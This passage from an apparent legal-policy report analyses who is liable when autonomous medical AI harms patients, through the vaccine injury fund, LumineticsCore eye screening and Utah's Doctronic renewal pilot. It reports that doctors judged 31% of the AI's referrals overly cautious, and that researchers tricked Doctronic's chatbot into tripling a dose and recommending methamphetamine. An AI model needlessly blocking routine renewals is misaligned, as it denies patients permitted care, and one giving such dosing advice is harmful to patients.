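The rule might also apply when a doctor's review is only nominal. The nurse in *Reyes* had read the insert, but the court noted that clinics like hers worked like an assembly line and often had no time for individual judgement. A doctor who spends 18 seconds on each renewal is in a similar position, and a vendor whose logs record that speed has reason to know it. This would extend the rule beyond the vaccine cases, neither of which involved a doctor who reviewed too quickly. But it would give vendors a reason to care about the quality of review, which the Alabama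 ruling on HeartWise did not.

An adequate warning for the woman with the bleeding ulcer, whose blood thinner the system renewed, would state in a language she understands that no clinician will check the renewal before it takes effect and that the system cannot read scanned letters. It would also include how often the system makes serious mistakes, if the vendor knows, and how to ask for a pharmacist instead.

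The patient would still struggle to use such a warning. Davis could have compared two risks, but this patient does not know whether the clinic stored the hospital's letter as text or as an image. She cannot tell from an error rate of one in 10,000 whether her own renewal is wrong. She could ask for a pharmacist every time, but if every patient did that, the clinic would gain nothing from the software. Texas courts had already excused manufacturers from warning about very rare allergies, partly because people who don't know they have the allergy cannot act on the warning. The Fifth Circuit found that reasoning irrelevant to polio vaccine, but a software vendor could try the same argument for errors that nobody can predict.

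A more useful notice would ask the patient to tell the clinic if she had been in hospital since her last renewal. But a vendor that knows enough to write this could instead have the software ask patients this and send anyone who answers yes to a pharmacist. A printed notice might satisfy the duty to warn, so the patient would need a design-defect claim to argue that the vendor should have built the question into the software.

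### Congress replaces the lawsuits

A 1985 critique in the Cato Institute's archive argued that the judges in *Reyes* and similar cases were unwittingly threatening public health to help a few badly injured plaintiffs. The vaccine market was in serious trouble by then, but mainly because of the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (DTP). Parents blamed that vaccine for disabilities and developmental delays.

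According to the Supreme Court's *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth LLC* (2011), plaintiffs filed nine product liability suits against DTP makers between 1978 and 1981, and more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American makers withdrew. The third, Lederle, estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales, and when it had production problems in 1984, the country ran short of vaccine. In *Reyes*, the Fifth Circuit had found a strong argument for making manufacturers bear the cost of injuries and pass it on to customers, but it did not discuss what would happen if they left the market instead.

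Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986, which created a no-fault fund. The fund pays for injuries without proof that anyone was careless or that the vaccine was defective. The Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026) explains how the fund works. Buyers pay a tax of $0.75 on each dose. An injured person files a petition against the federal health secretary, and a court officer called a special master decides it. An official table lists the injuries associated with each vaccine and how soon they appear. If the petitioner's injury matches the table, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it. Otherwise the petitioner has to prove causation.

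The fund covers medical care, lost earnings, and pain and suffering, but not punitive damages. It pays $250,000 for a death. People generally must petition before suing a maker for more than $1,000, and anyone who accepts an award gives up the right to sue. The Act also undid much of *Davis* and *Reyes* for the vaccines it covers. A maker that follows federal rules is now generally protected from failure-to-warn claims if it warned the patient or the patient's doctor.

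HRSA, the agency that runs the programme, reports in *Data & Statistics* (2026) that people had filed about 30,100 petitions by August 2026. The fund had compensated 13,310 of them and paid out about $5.6 billion, including lawyers' fees, while 13,360 petitions had failed. *Report from the Department of Justice* (Pearlman, 2025) gives a higher success rate for recent petitions, about 85% of those decided between June 2024 and November 2025. HRSA says that about one person is compensated per million doses, but its own figures for 2006 to 2024 (11,050 awards and 5.65 billion doses) work out at nearly two. About 60% of compensation comes from settlements in which the government has not concluded that the vaccine caused the injury.

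The programme is slow and still involves lawyers. The Act aimed for a decision within 240 days, but HRSA reports an average of two to three years. Congress has capped the number of special masters at eight, and the Congressional Research Service counts more than 3,400 pending petitions. Lawyers' fees and costs made up about 31% of spending in the 2025 fiscal year.

### Bruesewitz and the end of design claims

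Hannah Bruesewitz began having seizures within 24 hours of a DTP vaccination in April 1992, when she was six months old. A special master rejected her parents' petition, so they sued Wyeth, which had bought Lederle, and argued that the vaccine's design was defective.

The 1986 Act protects makers from liability for side effects that were "unavoidable even though the vaccine was properly prepared" and carried proper warnings. The parents argued that makers were still liable for side effects that a better design would have avoided. The Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to two, holding that the Act bars all design-defect claims over vaccine side effects. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the majority that a different vaccine could always have avoided a given side effect, so the parents' reading would make the word "unavoidable" meaningless. He also noted that the Act mentions manufacturing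 and warnings but not design. Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that a side effect is unavoidable only if no feasible design would remove it without compromising the vaccine's cost and usefulness.

The majority accepted that design-defect suits compensate victims and encourage better designs, but it thought the fund would do the first and federal agencies the second. A similar bargain for AI would therefore depend heavily on how well regulators could judge and improve the software.

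### A fund for medical AI

Congress could set up a similar fund for medical AI. Vendors or clinics might pay a levy on each autonomous decision, and injured patients would claim from the fund instead of suing. The fund would help most when nobody was careless and the software had no identifiable defect. A patient harmed by a prescription renewal that nobody can explain could be paid without showing what went wrong inside the model.

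She would still have to show that the renewal caused her injury. A table could cover some cases, such as a major bleed within 90 days of a renewal that contradicted a hospital's written instruction. Missed diagnoses would be much harder to cover, because the patient was already ill and might have done badly anyway. Vaccine makers also got their protection when lawsuits were driving them out of the market, whereas lawsuits over medical AI are still rare.

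The main objection is that a flat levy does not reward the safer maker. Suppose two vendors each handle a million renewals a year. One vendor's system injures 10 patients and the other's injures 40, and the fund pays each patient $200,000. To raise the $10 million it needs, the fund charges $5 per renewal, so each vendor pays $5 million. If the safer vendor spends $600,000 on a fix that halves its injuries, the fund saves $1 million. Both vendors' levies fall by $500,000, so the safer vendor loses $100,000 on the fix. If the law fixed the levy, as it does the vaccine tax, the vendor would get nothing back.

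The levy could vary with each vendor's safety record, as employers' insurance premiums for workplace injuries do. The safer vendor would then keep the whole $1 million and come out $400,000 ahead. Alternatively, the fund could pay patients first and recover the money from careless vendors, as British car insurers can under the law on self-driving cars.

Safety records are hard to compare. Serious injuries are rare, so a small vendor could have a good or bad year by luck. A system that renews blood thinners will injure more people than one that renews hay fever tablets, even if it makes fewer mistakes, so the fund would have to adjust for the type of patient and drug. After a major update, last year's injuries may also be a poor guide to the current software's safety. The fund could get more data by having pharmacists check a random sample of each vendor's decisions and basing part of the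 levy on the errors they find. It would need to choose the sample itself, because vendors would pay more for each error found and so have a reason to avoid finding them.

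## An eye test that diagnoses without a specialist: LumineticsCore

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, usually has no symptoms until a late stage, when it can cause blindness, so eye experts recommend a test every year. Many people with diabetes miss it, partly because it means a separate appointment with a specialist. In April 2018 the FDA authorised software called IDx-DR to do the test in an ordinary clinic, without a specialist looking at the images. It was the first AI system the agency had allowed to make a diagnosis alone. The maker has since renamed the software LumineticsCore and itself Digital Diagnostics. The company tells clinics that it accepts liability for the software's performance, which very few AI vendors do.

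### How the test works

A medical assistant seats the patient at a retinal camera and takes two photographs of each eye. The software checks whether the images are clear enough and, if not, prompts the assistant to retake them, sometimes after using drops to widen the pupils. If it detects "more than mild" retinopathy, the clinic should refer the patient to an eye specialist. Otherwise, the patient should return for another test in 12 months. According to Digital Diagnostics' *Closing the Care Gap* (2025), existing clinic staff can run the test and get the result on the spot, and no specialist reads the images afterwards.

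A family doctor may pass the result on to the patient, but most family doctors cannot grade retinal photographs, so they have no real way to check it. The result is therefore an autonomous decision even when a doctor delivers it. The test can also take place outside a doctor's office. Medical Device Network reports that the company has installed the system in nine patient service centres in Alabama run by Labcorp, a laboratory company.

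The FDA authorised the software only for adults aged 22 or over who had diabetes but no previous diagnosis of retinopathy, and clinics had to use one particular model of camera. They were not to use it on pregnant women, whose retinopathy can worsen quickly, or on anyone who had persistent blurred vision, floaters, or a history of eye surgery, laser treatment or injections. The software screens only for diabetic eye disease, so someone with a negative result could still have glaucoma.

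### The trial behind the authorisation

The company tested the software on 900 people with diabetes at ten American primary care sites. None had a history of retinopathy. Clinic staff ran the test after a few hours of training. Professional photographers then took more detailed images of the same eyes, and a specialist centre at the University of Wisconsin graded them. Both methods gave a usable result for 819 people:

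| Software's result | Specialist centre found disease | Specialist centre found no disease |
|---|---:|---:|
| Positive | 173 | 65 |
| Negative | 25 | 556 |

The software caught 173 of the 198 people with more than mild disease, a sensitivity of 87%. It correctly cleared 556 of the other 621, a specificity of 90%. Both figures beat the targets of 85% and 82.5% set before the trial. The company's founder, the ophthalmologist Michael Abràmoff, led the published study, so the outside grading matters to its credibility.

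About one in eight people with the disease got a negative result. False alarms were more common, making up 65 of the 238 positive results, but the harm to those patients was mainly an unnecessary visit.

A Dutch study, also published in 2018, tested an earlier version on patients in routine diabetes care. The software's sensitivity was 91% under one system for grading retinopathy and 68% under another, with similar specificity under both. A patient suing over a missed diagnosis might therefore have to argue about which grading system defines a miss.

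### Who answers for a wrong result

In a sales sheet for clinics, Digital Diagnostics says it "assumes liability for the performance of its AI algorithms". Abràmoff has said the company also carries malpractice insurance, which doctors normally buy.

The promise, as worded, covers the algorithm but not a clinic's choice of patients, handling of the camera or arrangements for follow-up. It also leaves some important questions to each clinic's contract, such as whether the company will pay the clinic's legal costs and up to what limit. The hardest question is probably what "performance" means. If the software misses one case in eight, as it did in the trial, it is performing as the company advertised. A clinic would want the contract to say that the company is responsible for those misses too.

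Abràmoff and his co-authors have argued for a broader version of this arrangement as a general rule, a position summarised by Cestonaro, Delicati and colleagues (2023) in *Defining medical liability when artificial intelligence is applied on diagnostic algorithms*. In Abràmoff's view, the creator of an autonomous system should be liable for harm when the clinic uses it properly and as labelled, and should buy malpractice insurance. The clinic would remain responsible for using and maintaining the system properly. If the system only assists a doctor, the doctor would remain fully liable.

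The argument depends on who can prevent the error. A family doctor buys the test because she can't read retinal images, so threatening her with a lawsuit won't make the readings more accurate. The company can improve the algorithm, and it sees results from many clinics. Abràmoff has an interest in the rule, since doctors are more likely to buy a test that doesn't expose them to lawsuits, but enforcing it would also cost his company money.

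In 2019 the American Medical Association, which represents doctors, adopted a similar policy. It wanted developers of autonomous systems to accept liability for misdiagnoses caused directly by a system's failure, and to carry insurance for that liability. It also wanted anyone who requires doctors to use a system, such as an employer, to be liable if the mandate stops the doctors from reducing the risk.

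*AI in Cardiac Imaging*, a British paper by Fenech and Buston (2020), suggests that liability should move towards the manufacturer as a system becomes more autonomous, provided that the clinician can prove she used it exactly as intended. This condition favours the vendor. To meet it, a clinic would need records showing that it asked each patient about pregnancy, symptoms and earlier eye treatment.

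### Three patients

Suppose a man with diabetes takes the test at his family doctor's clinic. He meets all the conditions for using it, the images are clear, and the result is negative. Eight months later he loses much of the sight in one eye to retinopathy that was already visible in the photographs. Under Abràmoff's rule, the company should pay. The man would still have to show that earlier treatment would probably have saved his sight, but he wouldn't have to show that the doctor was careless.

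He might sue the doctor anyway. The American College of Radiology's *Who Is Responsible and Liable* reports a survey in which 66% of the public thought the physician should be held responsible for an AI error, and 33% thought the vendor should. If the company has promised to cover the clinic's losses from such claims, the doctor is protected but still has to go through the lawsuit.

The second patient is pregnant, but the medical assistant does not ask about pregnancy, and the eye test is negative. Her retinopathy then worsens rapidly, and nobody examines her eyes again before she loses her sight. The software may have read the photographs correctly, since the disease may have been mild that day. The clinic is responsible under Abràmoff's rule because it used the test on someone the label excluded. This seems right if the label was clear and the clinic ignored it, but less obviously so if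 the vendor could have built a question about pregnancy into the software before every test, or if its sales staff encouraged the clinic to test everybody.

The third patient gets a correct positive result but never sees a specialist. Digital Diagnostics tells patients in a leaflet that a positive result means they need to see a specialist for immediate care. Because the result was correct, any claim would be against the clinic, perhaps because nobody made the referral or noticed that the patient hadn't gone. If the clinic did both and the patient still stayed away, a jury may well blame the patient.

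This last failure could be the most common. In the ACCESS trial, which Wolf and colleagues published in 2024, the software tested people aged 8 to 21 with diabetes, all younger than the FDA's label allowed. Of the 25 with an abnormal result, 16 saw an eye specialist. If the 173 people whom the software correctly flagged in the original trial had followed up at the same rate, 62 would have gone without care, compared with the 25 whom it missed. Adults may behave differently, and an immediate result probably helps. In LSHTM's *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026), people who had AI-supported screening were almost twice as likely to attend follow-up as the comparison group. But a vendor that is liable only for its algorithm has little financial reason to contact patients who miss their follow-up.

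### When federal law protects the vendor

Federal law might prevent the man with the missed diagnosis from suing the company successfully. The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 bar states from imposing medical device safety requirements that are "different from, or in addition to" federal ones. The Supreme Court treats the duties behind a tort claim as state requirements, because a verdict that a device needed a different design or warning would oblige the manufacturer to make that change.

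A maker's protection from lawsuits depends largely on how its device reached the market. The FDA reviews the riskiest devices, in class III, through premarket approval, which examines each device in detail. *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a balloon catheter with this approval that burst during a heart procedure. The Supreme Court barred the patient's claims by eight votes to one because the federal government had set requirements for that specific device, and the claims would have added to those requirements or differed from them.

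Many other devices reach the market through the 510(k) process, which requires them to be substantially equivalent to an older device. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court allowed claims over a pacemaker cleared this way. The FDA had compared the pacemaker with an existing device and had not set specific requirements for its design. The Court noted that a 510(k) review took an average of 20 hours, compared with 1,200 for premarket approval.

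LumineticsCore took a third route, De Novo classification, which is for low- or moderate-risk devices with no older equivalent. The FDA puts most of these devices in class II and writes "special controls" for them. Later makers of equivalent devices can then use the 510(k) process (FDA, 2026). Neither *Riegel* nor *Lohr* settles whether special controls are specific enough to block a patient's claims.

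The leading case on the question, *Dickson v. Dexcom Inc*, also involves diabetes. Katelyn Dickson wore a Dexcom G6, a skin patch that measures blood sugar and sounds an alarm if the level falls too low. In October 2022 her blood sugar dropped while she was driving, and she crashed at 65 miles per hour. She sued Dexcom, alleging that the device had failed to alert her. In July 2024, Judge James Cain of the US District Court for the Western District of Louisiana found that the FDA's special controls for such monitors were specific requirements. They covered clinical testing, data transmission and the label, which had to give the device's accuracy at different blood sugar levels and its rate of missed alerts. Dickson had not accused Dexcom of breaking these rules, so in the judge's view she was asking for more than the FDA had required.

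He gave her one more chance to support her claim that Dexcom should have updated its warnings. She produced two published analyses of injury and malfunction reports. In September the US District Court for the Western District of Louisiana dismissed that claim too, partly because one analysis came out after her crash and neither showed that the risk was greater than the FDA had known.

A federal judge in San Diego agreed in *Higginbottom v. Dexcom, Inc* (August 2024). Anthony Higginbottom, a minor, had died in a crash after his G6 allegedly gave a false high reading and he took insulin he did not need. The judge did not find the claims against the maker of his insulin pump preempted, because that company had not argued that its device was subject to specific class II requirements. He dismissed those claims for other reasons but allowed the plaintiffs to try again. One reason was that California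 does not allow strict liability claims over the design of prescription medical devices, so a patient there could lose such a claim even if federal law did not preempt it.

These are trial-court decisions, so other judges need not follow them. The defence lawyer Tauber (2024) welcomed *Dickson* as the first ruling of its kind, but acknowledged that the overwhelming majority of lower courts had read *Lohr* as ruling out preemption for devices without premarket approval. In a 2020 case about blood-clot filters, the Ninth Circuit found the FDA's controls too general to displace state law because they addressed risks common to many devices, such as infection. A New York judge reached a similar conclusion about a De Novo device in *Desch v. Merz* (2023). FMG Law notes that that result depended on the particular documents the FDA had issued for the device.

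A court could rule either way on LumineticsCore. The FDA's controls are clearly specific to retinal software. They require the maker to measure sensitivity and specificity, train users, and warn that patients need follow-up care. But they set no minimum sensitivity, and a patient's lawyer could argue that requiring a company to measure accuracy does not settle how accurate the software has to be. The monitor rules in *Dickson* did include performance standards.

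The Supreme Court has since strengthened the vendors' position. In June 2026, in *Monsanto v. Durnell*, it blocked a claim that a weedkiller should have carried a cancer warning, and relied heavily on *Riegel*. Reed Smith's *More on Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026), written for lawyers who defend device makers, argues that the decision also defeats claims that new evidence has made an approved device's warnings inadequate. It is less clear that the decision helps makers of De Novo devices. The Center for Agricultural Law and Taxation's *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings* explains that Monsanto had to use a government-approved label and could not change it without permission. The special controls for a De Novo device, by contrast, might only list what its label must cover.

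Even strong preemption leaves some claims open. A patient may be able to sue a maker for breaking a federal rule, for example by releasing an update without the testing that the FDA required. In May 2026 a Maryland judge allowed claims of poor user training and misleading marketing, among others, over a device with full premarket approval. Reed Smith's *DiToto Is a Total Mess* (2026) criticizes nearly all of that ruling, and *Durnell*, which came a month after the ruling, may make it harder to defend.

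### Nobody left to sue

Preemption would leave the 52-year-old man with little chance of compensation. If a court follows *Dickson*, his claims about the software's design and warnings fail. His family doctor used the test as labelled and had no reason to doubt it, so she was not negligent. Neither was the medical assistant, so the clinic is not vicariously liable. He could argue that the clinic was careless to buy the test, but the FDA had authorised it after a trial in clinics much like this one.

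Patients in the older device cases had a doctor to blame. In *Riegel*, the doctor had inflated the balloon beyond the pressure on its label. Dickson was pregnant when she crashed, and the G6's guide told pregnant women not to use it. Her doctor had recommended it during an earlier pregnancy, and had received more than $145,000 from Dexcom between 2019 and 2022. Dickson sued only Dexcom, but a malpractice claim against the doctor would have been plausible. The man with the missed diagnosis does not have that alternative, because the system replaced the specialist he might have sued for misreading his photographs.

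The company's acceptance of liability may not help him either. If it has promised only to cover the clinic's losses, it owes nothing when the clinic has none. He could try to enforce the promise as a warranty, since some courts allow claims over a device maker's voluntary promises, but the court in *Dickson* rejected a warranty claim along with the others. A vendor could solve this problem by agreeing in its contracts to pay patients directly for missed diagnoses, or not to raise preemption when they sue.

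Vendors may prefer to keep the defence. In AJMC (2026), law professor Brian Sheppard predicts that companies developing medical AI will be better able to shield themselves from liability.

### What accepting liability rewards

A vendor that actually pays for missed diagnoses has a strong reason to reduce them. LumineticsCore's vendor can also buy insurance fairly easily, because the software looks for one disease in one kind of photograph and a trial has measured how often it fails. Insurance for a system that answers any medical question would be much harder to price.

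Liability gives the company a stronger incentive to reduce missed cases than false alarms. Suppose the company made the software more cautious, so that in a group like the one in the trial it caught 10 more of the 25 missed patients but sent 60 more healthy people to a specialist. The company's exposure to claims would fall by about 40%. If each unnecessary visit cost $200, patients and their insurers would pay the additional $12,000. That is probably worth it to protect 10 people's eyesight, but the company would have much the same reason to make the software even more cautious if doing so caught only one more patient for another 60 false alarms. Clinics might object before then, because specialists get tired of seeing healthy patients.

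Accepting liability also gives the vendor a reason to keep the intended use narrow. The vendor can exclude patients for whom the software is unreliable, which makes the test safer as long as clinics respect the label. But each exclusion also moves liability from the vendor to the clinic, so the vendor may be tempted to exclude patients whom the software could test well. Those patients then need a specialist, and they may be the ones who were not seeing one in the first place. The vendor's main reason not to exclude too many patients is that a clinic will not pay much for a test it can use on only a few.

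If more courts follow *Dickson*, a vendor could get most of the same legal protection without promising to pay for misses. Digital Diagnostics would then be paying for misses while its competitors might not have to, and it would need clinics to value its promise enough to cover the cost.

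## Prescription renewals by AI in Utah: Doctronic

In October 2025, Utah agreed to let an AI system renew prescriptions, a job that state law had reserved for licensed professionals. The system belongs to Doctronic, a company that runs a medical chatbot and a telehealth service with its own doctors. It can renew about 190 common drugs, including the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, so it could have handled the renewal for the 71-year-old woman with the bleeding ulcer. Because Doctronic is both the vendor and the institution, a patient has no separate clinic to sue.

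### What Utah waived and what it kept

Utah runs a regulatory sandbox, a time-limited programme in which a regulator waives some rules for a supervised trial. Utah's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024) allows the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy to sign an agreement with a company and the agency that regulates its field. The first term lasts up to 12 months, and the office may extend it twice. Any law that the agreement does not expressly waive or modify still applies.

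The parties signed the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* on October 23 and 24, 2025, though its title still includes the word "draft". In it, the state's Division of Professional Licensing promises not to act against Doctronic for letting its AI authorise prescription renewals without a licence, as long as the company keeps to the agreement.

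The Division makes a similar promise about the "named prescriber", the provider whose name goes on a renewal that the AI has authorised. It will not discipline that provider for unlawful or unprofessional conduct over the renewal. The promise applies only if the provider does nothing more than supply a name and has no direct contact with the patient or another health care provider.

The agreement does not waive any of patients' rights. Anyone harmed by the AI keeps every legal remedy against the company, and a named prescriber whom the Division will not discipline can still face a malpractice suit. Doctronic also agreed to indemnify the office and the Division, meaning it will cover their losses from claims arising from its work. The sandbox statute separately frees the state from responsibility for such claims, so a patient is unlikely to recover money from the regulators who approved the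 trial.

In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes the doctors' position differently. It tells the public that the licensing standards for the responsible professionals are "untouched" and that there is "an accountable practitioner behind every order". But the Division has agreed not to enforce some of those standards against a doctor who only lends a name, though the standards may be formally unchanged. That leaves malpractice law as the main way to hold such a doctor accountable.

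### From 250 patients to a monthly sample

A patient who wants a renewal proves her identity online and photographs her old bottle or its label. The system checks Surescripts, a national network of pharmacy records, for a more recent prescription. It then asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies and new medical events. It must pass the case to a doctor if the information conflicts, if the case is too complex, or if the drug may be causing complications. The patient can also ask for a doctor at any point. If none of this happens, the system can approve the renewal, and the agreement reduces the checking of its decisions in three phases:

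| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every decision, before a renewal reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone later | 5–10% of renewals, monthly |

By the definitions used here, phase one has human review, while renewals in phases two and three are autonomous decisions unless someone intervenes at the pharmacy.

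The signed agreement sets the threshold for phase one at 250 patients in total, while Medical Economics' *Utah lets AI refill chronic prescriptions in state-backed pilot program* (2026) gives it as 250 decisions in each class of drug. The thresholds differ because the state later changed the rule, according to the office's FAQ. Each group of drugs now moves to phase two separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group, and only with the office's approval.

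The change matters most for riskier drugs. Under the original rule, the system could have started renewing blood thinners without human review after 250 patients, even if hardly any of them took one. But 250 is still a small sample. If the system made a dangerous mistake once in every 1,000 renewals, 250 reviews would have a 78% chance of containing no such mistake.

### The pharmacist as the last check

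Once doctors stop checking renewals in advance, the pharmacist is the last person who can stop a bad one. Doctronic must mark each renewal as coming from an AI system, and a pharmacist with doubts can refer it to one of the company's doctors.

A pharmacist who examined each renewal carefully would provide human review of a kind. But the pharmacist normally sees the drug, the dose and the pharmacy's own records, not a letter from the hospital. The woman's renewal is for the same drug at the same dose, so it would look fine unless the pharmacist noticed that a hospital had just prescribed something for an ulcer. The office also says it designs the pilots "to change as little as possible about how a pharmacist works", so pharmacists are unlikely to get more time for these cases.

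Courts have often excused pharmacists from second-guessing a valid prescription because a doctor has already weighed the drug against the patient's needs. That reason is much weaker when no doctor has seen the renewal. Pharmacists could therefore face more liability without having any more information than before.

### The medical board objects

Utah's Medical Licensing Board advises the Division on doctors' conduct. The board says it learned of the agreement only after it was made (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). On April 20, 2026, 11 of its 14 members asked the state to suspend the programme. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports their argument that a renewal requires "reassessment and clinical decision-making". Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) quotes their warning that, without contact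 with a doctor, patients might stay on outdated treatment "for months or years".

In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), the board's chair, family doctor Alan Smith, gave an example much like the case of the woman with the ulcer. He noted that blood thinners can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer, and said he often finds that a patient's situation has changed after six months.

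The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) said that a doctor was still approving every renewal, so the pilot was "already operating safely at the standard of care". Officials offered to share data with the board and to consult it on later proposals. This was a reasonable defence of phase one, but the board was mainly worried about renewals without a doctor, which phase one does not include.

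Two weeks later, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy addressed another criticism in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), that Doctronic does not have to see a patient's medical record. The office accepts that a hospital discharge summary may show that a doctor has stopped a drug that still looks active in pharmacy data. But it recommends against requiring access to records. Doctronic would instead have to encourage patients to share their records or book a free telehealth visit, and patients could decline both.

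The office argued that people who renew prescriptions are often no better informed than the AI. Practices approve refills from a queue with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill, typically for 30 days, without the prescriber's authorisation. The office also cited an estimate that 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. A strict rule could shut out many of them, and people who go without their medicine can also be seriously harmed.

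The comparison is fair but limited, as the office acknowledged that a local pharmacist may know the patient and an emergency doctor can examine her. The office's claim that the drug list excludes the medicines for which records matter most is less convincing, because the same memorandum proposes several new safeguards for blood thinners, which are on the list. Before each refill, the system would ask about signs of bleeding, interacting drugs and recent procedures, and would send the case to a doctor if the patient answered yes to any question. The first refill would last only 30 days, the patient would have to see a doctor at about day 90, and the company would need current laboratory results. The question about procedures might well identify the woman with the ulcer, since a hospital would probably have put a camera into her stomach.

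### What the safety data can show

In May 2026, Utah published results from the pilot's first five months. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. The reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information about the rest, which went to a second doctor. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two thought the renewal was appropriate. Doctors judged 31% of the referrals overly cautious.

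If the system had been acting alone, it would have issued about 90 renewals in every 1,000 that a first doctor wanted to hold back, and about 30 that neither doctor approved. Most of these would probably have done no harm. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot, rates the reported disagreements from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk" and reports no serious safety incidents.

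The figures have two weaknesses. Doctronic's own doctors did the reviewing, though the state has since started an independent review. They also judged each renewal on the information that the AI had gathered, so if the AI lacked a hospital letter that ruled out a renewal, they could all still have agreed to it. Missing information also makes the absence of reported incidents only mildly reassuring. Doctronic has to report injuries it becomes aware of, but a hospital that treats a bleeding patient may not know which company renewed her prescription.

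Deliberate misuse is a separate risk. In March 2026, security researchers said they had tricked Doctronic's public chatbot into tripling a dose of pain medication and recommending methamphetamine as a treatment. The Utah system has some safeguards that the public chatbot lacks, according to Axios. The agreement also excludes controlled substances.

Doctronic was still in phase one about seven months after the January 2026 launch, when its co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that there were still "doctors in the loop". In July, the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon. Fierce Healthcare also reports that the company will check a 10% sample of cases in phase two, which is much weaker than the agreement's review of every decision for 1,000 patients. The original 12 months ended in October 2026, and according to the office's FAQ, the office would have to decide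 on any continuation because renewal isn't automatic.

### A malpractice policy and a disclaimer

Doctronic says it has a first-of-its-kind malpractice policy for its AI, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*. But *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), also from Stanford Law School, notes that Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for the system. The latter summarises an article by Michelle Mello, who also co-wrote the study of 51 software injury cases.

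The office quoted the terms in its May memorandum. In them, the company claimed that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and denied that its services created a doctor–patient relationship. It also limited damages for each claim to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Medical Economics put the fee at $4 a renewal, so the limit for most patients would have been $200.

Doctronic's disclaimer of liability could make its malpractice policy useless to patients. A liability insurer pays only what the company legally owes, and if a court enforced the disclaimer, Doctronic would owe the patient little or nothing.

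The October 2025 agreement did not require the company to carry insurance, only to meet a general duty to have enough "financial resources" to use the AI responsibly. It preserved patients' "legally available" remedies but did not stop the company from asking patients to waive them. Applicants must submit an insurance policy before they sign an agreement, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*, but submitting a policy does not commit them to keeping it.

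### When courts refuse to enforce a waiver

A court might well have refused to enforce Doctronic's disclaimer. The leading case is *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963). A Los Angeles hospital required Hugo Tunkl to sign a form before it would admit him. The form released the hospital from liability for its employees' negligence, as long as the hospital had chosen them carefully. The California Supreme Court held the release invalid.

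The court said it would not enforce waivers from a business that is suitable for public regulation and offers an important, often essential service to anyone who meets its conditions. Such a business has much more bargaining power than its customers as a result. It makes them accept a standard contract, with no option to pay more for protection against negligence, and then has control over them or their property. A business doesn't have to meet every part of this description for its waiver to be unenforceable, but a hospital meets all of it.

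Utah's Supreme Court used the same test in *Berry v. Greater Park City Co.* (2007), which involved a badly injured ski racer. The court enforced his waiver of ordinary negligence claims because a ski race is not an essential service, but it let him pursue a gross negligence claim. Renewing a blood thinner is much more like hospital care than like ski racing. Doctronic could reply that its customers are free to go to a doctor or pharmacist instead, but it asked Utah for the trial partly because rural patients have trouble seeing a doctor, which weakens that argument.

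Patients should no longer have to rely on *Tunkl* if the state enforces its new rules. In May the office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the limit on damages for AI renewals. The state's presentation to the medical board, *Healthcare AI*, lists changes to the terms "to clarify liability" among the improvements to the pilot. The office now tells the public that participating companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm and must either carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or insure themselves. A company that insures itself pays claims from its own funds, which gives patients little protection if it is a start-up that may run out of money.

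### The newer pilots

Utah has set clearer targets for some later companies. Legion Health's system renews psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, doctors must review its first 250 requests before the system acts, with a target of agreeing with it on more than 98% of them. They review the next 1,000 after it acts, with a target of more than 99%. Doctronic's original agreement listed what to measure but set no passing score. Both the 91% and 97% figures for Doctronic's results so far would miss Legion's first target.

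By October 2026 the state had added three more pilots. Nolla Health's AI diagnoses mild acne and issues first prescriptions for creams and other topical treatments. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that a doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the system issues prescriptions on its own and a doctor reviews them daily. After that, doctors review a weekly sample. August AI will renew prescriptions, and Expect Fitness will design pelvic floor exercise programmes, but neither had started by October 8.

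The office's FAQ describes stricter rules for pilots like Nolla's. In the first stage, two doctors must approve each prescription. After a severe injury, regulators must be notified within 24 hours and the system must return to full human review. Doctronic's original agreement had no such automatic return to human review. The state is also bringing in outside evaluators, according to *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026).

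Two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on to the state's experiment, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026). If they used such tools for their own patients, an injured patient could again sue an institution as well as a vendor.

### One bad renewal in each phase

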